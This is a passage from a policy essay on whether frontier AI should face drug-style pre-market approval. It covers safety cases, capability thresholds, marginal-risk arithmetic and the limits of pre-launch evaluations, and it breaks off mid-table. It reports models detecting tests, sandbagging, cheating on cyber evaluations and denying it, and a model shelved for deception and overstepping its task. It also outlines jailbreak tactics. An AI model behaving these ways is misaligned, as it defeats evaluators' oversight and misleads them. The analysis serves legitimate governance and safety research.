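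Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, sees a deeper difficulty in how little anyone knows about how a model could fail. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it. Medicine took a century or more to reach that point. For frontier AI, some possible harms have no agreed probability, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Estimates of total risk, such as the nuclear calculation, add up the probabilities of separate events, so omitting any event makes the total too low. In *An FDA for AI?*, the published version of the argument, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) count this uncertainty among the main reasons that drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly.

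Doctors could use anaesthetics and lithium for decades without understanding how they worked because they could see whether patients slept, recovered or died. Reviewers of AI models can't directly observe the outcome they care about most, since they can't run a trial that gives Osprey to would-be terrorists and counts the attacks. They have to measure something earlier in the chain, such as whether the model can explain a laboratory procedure, and it is uncertain how well such tests predict real harm. The FDA also accepts indirect measures in some cases, such as an early sign of benefit under its accelerated approval programme, but the company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Reviewers of AI models could confirm that a test predicts catastrophic harm only after such harm had occurred.

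Failure rates are also less informative when someone is trying to cause the failure. A bolt on an aircraft wears out by accident, but an attacker can try thousands of prompts until one gets past Osprey's refusals. Once the attacker posts that prompt online, a failure that testers saw once in a million attempts may happen every time someone copies the prompt. All copies of Osprey share the same weights, so they would all fail together, like the generators at Fukushima. Unlike pills or turbines, models can also respond to the test itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

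These problems led Carpenter to consider bank stress tests as an alternative comparison. In a stress test, examiners ask whether a bank would survive an extreme event, without needing to know how often that event occurs. This is closer to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a company can release a product, so officials would have to invent the link between the test and approval.

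The shortage of failure data may be partly temporary. The AI incidents of summer 2026 gave investigators some cases to study, though far fewer than aviation's crashes and near misses. The AI Now Institute argues that requiring approval itself produces knowledge. Companies learned a great deal about how drugs work because the FDA wouldn't let them sell them without evidence. An AI regulator might have the same effect, although its first decisions would rest on poor data.

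A model that runs on the company's servers is easier to control after approval than a medicine. In 1937 the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous elixir, while Anthropic cut off Fable 5 worldwide within hours. Open weights are harder to control than any pill, since users can copy them indefinitely. Product review therefore suits hosted models much better than downloadable ones, provided that nobody steals the weights.

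### Osprey in a drug-style review

Suppose Larkfield finishes Osprey at the end of 2026 and enters it into the FDA's process on 1 January 2027. The table is based on the shortest times in the FDA's guide, with "several months" counted as three and a priority review for Osprey.

| Stage | Time | What Larkfield might do | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the first trial | 30 days | Submit laboratory tests and a security plan | End of January 2027 |
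| Phase 1 | Three months | Have 50 vetted experts look for dangerous abilities | End of April 2027 |
| Phase 2 | Three months | Give 300 selected customers access | End of July 2027 |
| Phase 3 | One year | Compare 3,000 users with a group that has no access | End of July 2028 |
| Check of the application | 60 days | Submit the full results | End of September 2028 |
| Priority review | Six months | Answer officials' questions | End of March 2029 |

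Osprey would reach the public after 27 months. That is quick for a medicine, which Amodei says usually takes seven or eight years, but very slow for AI. A competitor releasing four models every seven weeks would release about 67 while Osprey was under review. Few companies could keep up that pace for two years, so a slower one may be a fairer comparison. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview nine weeks after announcing that model, and at that rate Osprey would still arrive about 13 generations late.

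There is no good reason to apply most of this timetable to AI. Drug trials take years because researchers must recruit patients and wait for their bodies to respond. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and finish many tests in days, though studies of how people use a model take longer. Even if Larkfield could finish all its trials in a month, the application check and priority review would still take eight months. A competitor releasing four models every seven weeks would release about 20 in those eight months.

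Under a pilot scheme, the FDA aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that match national health priorities. The first product to complete it was Augmentin XR, an existing antibiotic returning to the market, so its review is weak evidence of how quickly officials could judge something new. The June order provides for 30 days of government access to a covered model, which is as long as the FDA gets just to decide whether a drug's first human trial may start.

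A regulator could also reduce the number of full reviews by examining each underlying model thoroughly and then checking only what is different about each product based on it. Several products can come from one model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. The 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumed that each leading company would carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year. This approach would work as long as later changes didn't add dangerous abilities, and a rule for approving changes in advance might help ensure that.

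### Approving future changes in advance

Drug companies need the FDA's approval for major changes in how they make an approved product, and the agency aims to decide on each request within four months. It received 1,667 of these requests in fiscal 2025. If an AI model changes every few weeks, the version under review would often be out of date before a four-month review ended.

The FDA has a quicker way to handle changes to AI in medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Any change outside the plan may need a new review.

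For example, a company might sell a program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on images not used to train it. The company could release that update the day it passed. The plan could not cover cancer detection, because that would be a different use.

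Larkfield could write a similar plan for Osprey. It might cover new filters against known attacks, with tests to confirm that they block those attacks without refusing too many ordinary requests. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June would fit such a plan well. Larkfield could also promise to repeat its hacking and biology tests after each round of retraining, and to ask for a new review if the scores rose above an agreed limit. Connecting Osprey to tools that let it control customers' computers would require a new review regardless of the scores.

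Retraining is the weak point of advance approval for general models. The X-ray program has one job, so testing it on a good set of images can show whether an update made it worse. If Larkfield retrains Osprey to write better code, the model may also become better at breaking into networks or at some task nobody thought to test. The FDA's experience doesn't yet show whether such plans can work for general models. Rost counts more than 1,250 authorised AI devices, 76% in radiology, but none that uses generative AI. For now, advance approval looks more suitable for improvements to a model's safeguards than for changes to the model itself.

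### The case for borrowing parts of the system

A government can use one of the best features of drug approval, the gradual increase in exposure, without adopting the whole process. A few volunteers take a drug before hundreds of patients do, and the results of each stage determine whether the next one begins. AI companies already use limited previews, but wider release often doesn't depend on the results in this way. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and neither the company nor the government published what result would have extended it. Mark and Scher favour contact between developers and regulators at every stage, so that fewer unexpected risks appear after approval.

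The nuclear process offers something similar earlier. The NRC requires a company to plan for accidents before it builds, when design changes are still relatively cheap. Mark and Scher suggest that AI developers could be required to include comparable protections, such as keeping a dangerous model on computers with no outside connection. Officials wouldn't have to predict everything the model could do. These protections could also guard against theft and escape during internal use, which approval at launch wouldn't cover.

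Product review also puts the burden of proof on the maker. The company pays for the trials, and its product stays off the market if the evidence is poor. During the Fable shutdown, Anthropic and the government argued over a single jailbreak after customers had already started using the model. An approval regime would have made Anthropic present its evidence before launch. But frontier AI has no agreed standard of safety, so a company can't know what it has to prove.

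The power to refuse approval also affects how companies behave between applications. A drug company earns much of its profit from new products, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Carpenter considers this incentive an important feature of drug regulation. It would probably be even stronger in AI, where companies replace their main product several times a year. According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA has the most power just before a product enters the market and much less afterwards. Fines alone are unlikely to have the same effect, since large technology companies can treat them as an ordinary cost.

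Critics reply that delaying a general model would do much more harm than delaying a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back one model could slow progress in medicine, fraud detection and cyber defence at once. This is a serious objection to a review that lasts months, but it is less convincing against staged access, because hospitals and security teams could use the model while officials were still deciding about everyone else. Their access would depend on who chose the early customers, which was also the problem with the arrangements of summer 2026.

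The same critics expect approval to favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive a delay. AI Now, which is much friendlier to regulation, agrees that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition among drug companies. Carpenter's work suggests this would be hard to avoid, because approval is easier to run when regulators have only a few producers to watch. A government could exempt small developers, but a small company can adapt a powerful open-weight model at low cost, and its version may be as dangerous as one from Google or OpenAI.

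## Why is there no agreed standard for a safe enough model?

Governments and developers have used or proposed five kinds of safety standard for frontier models, based on the computation used in training, the model's dangerous abilities, the harm it will probably cause, the protections around it, or the developer's argument that it is safe. People who agree on the kind of standard still disagree about how strict it should be, partly because the evidence is poor and partly because they would accept different amounts of risk.

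| Standard | What someone measures | Who sets the line today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Lawmakers | A poor guide to what the model can do |
| Capability threshold | Dangerous skills | Developers, apart from the NSA's classified cyber threshold | Results near the line are ambiguous |
| Estimated risk | The probability of harm multiplied by its size | Nobody, for frontier models | Too few attacks to estimate from |
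| Required safeguards | Filters, monitoring and security | Mostly developers | Attackers adapt, and a fixed list goes out of date |
| Safety case | The strength of a written argument | Whoever has the power to accept it | Reviewers may disagree or miss a danger |

Compute is the easiest of these to check in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* acknowledges that regulating abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training or release. Compute becomes a worse measure as engineers learn to train models more efficiently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a threefold improvement in efficiency as an example of normal progress. If that happened every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below the thresholds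 of both California and the EU. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover more harmless models. In any case, both jurisdictions use compute to decide which developers have duties, and neither treats a model below its threshold as safe.

Capability thresholds are more closely related to the danger, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached one. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic (2026) called a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

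A standard could instead list the protections that a developer must have. Checking that a filter exists is easier than predicting what a terrorist would do without it. Anthropic's earlier policies took this approach, with a set of required controls for each "AI Safety Level". The company now finds such lists too rigid for future models, and some of the controls may be unattainable. RAND, a research organisation, describes its strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Strong filters also block harmless work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology.

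### A safety case for cyber misuse

A safety case can combine several of these measures in one argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because the new abilities that emerge at each level make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

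Suppose Larkfield wants to sell access to Osprey through its own servers. Its top claim is that, over the next six months, Osprey will not make it significantly more likely that a small criminal group causes over $1 billion of damage in a cyberattack. Four claims support it:

1. Osprey cannot carry out a whole attack of that size. In 50 simulated company networks, it found software flaws but never reached the central servers without an expert's help.
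2. Osprey's filters stop criminals from getting expert-level help. They blocked 99% of the harmful requests in a test.
3. Larkfield catches people who keep trying. It closes an account after ten blocked requests.
4. Criminals cannot get a copy without the filters. Outside specialists tried to steal the weights and failed.

A reviewer checks the evidence for each claim, and then whether the claims together support the top one. The 99% figure sounds reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 requests:

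1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5

Closing the account after ten blocked requests reduces that chance to about 10%. But if anyone can open a new account with a new email address, an attacker who opens seven is back to even odds. The case therefore needs a fifth claim, about identity checks, with its own evidence. Larkfield might never have noticed the gap if it had reported only the filter's score.

The case could fail even if all the evidence is correct, for example because criminals split an attack into requests that look harmless one by one. It also leaves "significantly" undefined, so one reviewer may think a 10% rise in the danger is significant, while another would accept a doubling. Larkfield has organised its evidence well, but someone still has to choose the acceptable level of risk.

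Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this type about misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company's own list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic rates its conclusions with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and it acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A regulator would have to decide whether "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe is good enough.

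### How three companies define dangerous biology

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks with capability thresholds for biological weapons. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

| Company | Lower trigger | Higher trigger | What is supposed to follow |
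|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain known types of weapon and use them | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new ones | Filters, vetted access and security, then the same protections for more kinds of use |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Safeguards before release, then safeguards during development as well |
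| Google DeepMind | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level for biological misuse | A safety case before general release |

None of these triggers contains a number. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to an estimate of risk, because it refers to added expected harm. Anthropic's higher trigger depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so a model that made such specialists ten times faster might not meet it. The same test results could therefore meet one company's trigger but not another's.

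Anthropic also changed the wording of its higher threshold, effective 26 May 2026, two weeks before the release of Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding nearly meets the old wording but doesn't meet the new one.

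Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and the new text may well describe the danger better if scarce specialists are the main obstacle to new weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company still applied some protections against new weapons to Mythos 5. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, because companies already make many decisions before a model has clearly crossed a line. But Anthropic did not need any outside body's approval for the new wording, which it applied to its own product.

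### Three company decisions in 2026

The same company usually writes the standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model passes. Three decisions in 2026 followed this pattern, with very different results.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment also covered deployment. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons: nobody could say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments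 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. But it defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only the higher biology threshold would not trigger this promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Anthropic reasonably argues that a pause by one developer could leave the least careful ones in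 the lead, but every developer could make the same argument at the same time.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged that it had not crossed the higher biology threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the company's safety report. Experts used the model on two research scenarios. In the one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

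Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If the next model saves 30 days and scores 5 out of 10, an outsider cannot tell from the policy whether it has crossed the threshold. The tests may also be falling behind. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the judgement on the previous version and urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties. The newest automated test its reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May.

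Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" ultimately decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, asks for it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

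On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

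This is good evidence that a company can hold back a finished product without a government order. A federal reviewer might have approved it, because the June order's threshold concerns cyber abilities and OpenAI's main complaints were about deception and overreach. But OpenAI set the standard itself and can change it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "critical" cyber threshold in the company's framework. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting that framework. The new rules may be stricter, since the company was also adding monitoring that requires about 20% extra computation.

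### How much harm does one model add?

Companies often defend a release by pointing to its marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The calculation is simple if the numbers are known. Suppose terrorists attempt ten biological attacks a year, a successful attack kills 10,000 people, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without Osprey. The expected number of deaths is:

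10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 per year

The table compares this with two possible effects of releasing Osprey.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by Osprey | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, without Osprey | 100 | None | 100 years |
| 0.11% | 110 | 10 | 91 years |
| 0.5% | 500 | 400 | 20 years |

A government's decision to allow the launch could easily depend on whether the figure is 10 or 400 deaths a year, yet real attacks would rarely show which is right. The most likely result over ten years is no successful attack in every case, with a chance of about 90% without Osprey, 90% if Osprey has the small effect and 61% if it has the large one.

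An experiment would have to be very large. Researchers would need about 2,900 people in each of two groups, one with the model and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a rise to 0.11% would take about 1.6 million people in each group. Researchers can instead measure separate steps, such as growing a harmless microbe. But if Osprey doubles the number of people who complete that step, the effect on real attacks depends on where attackers usually fail. It could be large if most fail at growing the microbe, and close to zero if most never obtain a dangerous strain.

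The other numbers could change too. If Osprey encouraged more people to try, and attempts rose from ten to twenty a year with the same chance of success, it would add 100 deaths. A study of how well the model helps each attacker would not measure this increase.

### Disagreements that better evidence would not settle

Better evidence could eventually show how much Osprey helps attackers and how well its filters work, but not how much risk people ought to accept. Suppose everyone agreed on the figure of 400 added deaths. Across 8 billion people, that is one chance in 20 million per person each year, a tenth of the US nuclear safety goal for people who live near a plant. The same figure also amounts to an added chance each year of about 4% that a disaster kills 10,000 people. An official who looks at individual risk may approve the model, and one who gives extra weight to large disasters may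 refuse it, without either making a mistake.

The benefits raise a similar problem. If Osprey would help researchers develop a vaccine that saves 500 lives a year, blocking it would lead to more deaths than the attacks would, so some people would approve it. Others think a company has a stronger duty not to help kill people than to help save them, especially when the people exposed never agreed to the risk. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether its models' benefits justify the risks, but the company makes that judgement for everyone else.

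Another dispute is over which baseline to use when measuring a model's added risk. If competitors' models have already raised the chance of success to 0.45%, Osprey adds only 0.05 percentage points, or 50 deaths a year. That may be a fair measure of Larkfield's own contribution, because refusing Osprey would not remove the other models. But eight companies could each make the same argument in turn, and together they would have raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.5%, adding 400 deaths a year.

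The argument over Fable 5 in June was partly about whether to judge a model by the risk it adds to that of existing models or by its total danger. Anthropic found that other models could produce the same exploit, which supports a claim that Fable added little risk. The Commerce Department may have cared more about the total danger from such a capable model, and no law specified which measure to use.

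Company frameworks use different baselines. For their biology thresholds, Anthropic compares its higher level with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's 2025 framework compares its lower level with the tools of 2021. A fixed date stops the threshold from drifting as competitors release stronger models, but the baseline gradually becomes a less realistic measure of what else an attacker could use. When deciding what to release, both companies can also consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in the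 decision to go ahead.

### What standards bodies have agreed so far

Formal standards bodies have mostly agreed on procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the risks of AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. A certified company could still release a very dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk systems and missed their original deadlines.

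Agreeing a standard is difficult partly because safety thresholds can change faster than a committee can write one. An international standard commonly takes about three years to write. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One changed the higher biology threshold, and two changed the threshold for automated AI research. A committee that started from the February text would have been using outdated definitions by the summer. It might do better to standardise things that change more slowly, such as how developers report their tests and describe the model version they tested.

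The leading developers say they want a shared standard. Anthropic's policy concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised frameworks and stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. OpenAI has also proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Agreement on the principle now looks easier than it did when companies defended their own frameworks, but these statements don't yet commit any company to a standard set by someone else.

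### Should the criteria be secret?

Keeping a test secret has advantages. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them without making it less dangerous. Some questions would also be harmful to publish, since a good test of whether a model can help with weapons has to contain details about weapons. And a foreign government could learn from a cyber test which weaknesses worry American officials most.

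Secrecy about the threshold itself is harder to defend. Larkfield does not know what level it must meet and cannot check whether officials have applied the same level to a competitor. Outsiders also cannot correct mistakes. Mowshowitz and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could question Anthropic's judgements because Anthropic had published its threshold and much of its evidence. Nobody without a security clearance can examine the NSA's threshold in this way.

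A government could publish a general description of the level of ability it considers too dangerous and keep the test questions secret. China already does something like this for content, where the pass marks are public but each company keeps its own bank of questions. For cyber tests, independent experts with security clearances could check that the secret questions match the published level. Officials may object that even a general description would reveal what American networks cannot withstand. This justifies leaving out technical details, but a description as broad as the companies' own biology thresholds would help an attacker very little.

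## What can tests before launch show about a model's risks?

Whatever level of risk officials accept, they need evidence of whether a model exceeds it. Much of that evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm. Testers often have only days or weeks with a model, and they must use what they find to predict what a very large number of users could do with it after launch.

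Testers turn off a model's safeguards to find out whether it could do serious harm. They then turn the safeguards back on and try to bypass them to see whether they would prevent that harm. A reviewer needs both results and has to consider them separately, because a model can be very dangerous without its safeguards and fairly safe with them.

### From a threat scenario to a conclusion

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April 2026 and reported a significant improvement over earlier models at multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. This conclusion depends on a series of choices, and a mistake in any of them could make the model look more or less dangerous than it is.

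The testers began with a scenario in which an attacker who already has access to a company's network uses the model to take over the rest of it. Real criminals also have to get in, avoid arrest and make money from the attack, so a model that is excellent at taking over networks may still add little harm. The test could also understate the risk, since a model that does poorly in it might be very good at tricking employees into revealing their passwords.

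To test this scenario, the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A human professional would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*. But The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring. Completing the attack there can't show that the model would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

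Other tests cover much less of an attack. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a working exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Testers can repeat a narrow test like this many times, but it doesn't show whether the model would find the vulnerability by itself or know what to do after exploiting it.

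Testers then have to get the model to do its best, which is called elicitation. They choose its instructions and tools, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. If they choose badly, they will underestimate what a more patient attacker could achieve. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the filters on a public product can hide the model's real ability, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few results for statistical significance. Testers who can read the model's written reasoning have a better chance of telling whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert abilities than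 it believes.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles. The three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

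A small number of attempts is a bigger problem when the model fails them all. Suppose Larkfield's model, Osprey, would succeed in 5% of attempts. In a test of ten attempts, it would have about a 60% chance of failing every time, and the testers might report that it can't carry out the attack. An attacker who made 60 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. In reality, some failed attempts would alert the defenders, but an attacker can spread attempts over many companies.

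Test scores can also be too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A model that exploits a mistake in the test may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. But finding a way around the rules of a computer system is a large part of hacking, so testers should review what the model did before they discard the result.

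UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said that its simulations differ from real environments in important ways. "At least" is the right wording because a successful attempt shows the minimum a model can do. To estimate the probability of a disaster, a reviewer would also have to know how many criminals would use the model, how well their targets are defended and whether the safeguards would stop them, none of which the test measured.

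The institute has since answered part of the objection about easy targets. Its newest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their capability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

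### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory work in biology is hard to simulate on a computer. A model may answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly, but a beginner who follows its advice can still contaminate the samples. Researchers therefore sometimes compare how well people do the work with and without the model, instead of testing the model alone.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together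 resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells, with 80% succeeding compared with 62.5%. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely.

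The trial found no significant difference on the core tasks, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is stronger evidence that good test scores can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner. Experts and professional forecasters in a companion survey had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, about five times as many as did. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice these errors. Participants also used the models unevenly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful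 than any single model.

These figures are not a reliable estimate for the models of late 2026, because a newer model that gives correct sequences would remove one of the main obstacles the beginners faced, and people are getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer and ask again. However, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist.

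Repeating the trial for each new model would give better evidence, but the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, almost twice the 30 days of government access in the June order.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Testers check whether safeguards work by using the product much as an attacker would. They rewrite harmful requests, split them into innocent-looking parts or invent a reason why the model should help. Their most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different requests.

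Safeguards have become harder to break. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing several hours would probably discourage a casual user, but not a criminal group willing to spend a week on it.

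Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards need separate conclusions, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show. Anthropic sells the same model under both names, with strict safeguards as Fable and looser ones as Mythos. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released, and says the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A reviewer could accept both statements and approve Fable while restricting Mythos. But if someone later found such a jailbreak, Fable's users would have access to much the same abilities as Mythos customers.

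This distinction helps explain the June dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could write the same exploit was evidence about how dangerous the answer was, but it didn't show that the safeguards worked or that the same technique couldn't have produced something worse.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose Larkfield sends Osprey 3,000 harmful requests and its safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because Larkfield may have been lucky. The usual way to allow for luck is to find the highest failure rate, p, that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time:

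(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

Larkfield can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of clean tests. If Osprey then receives ten million harmful requests, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in ten million harmful requests at that rate |
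|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
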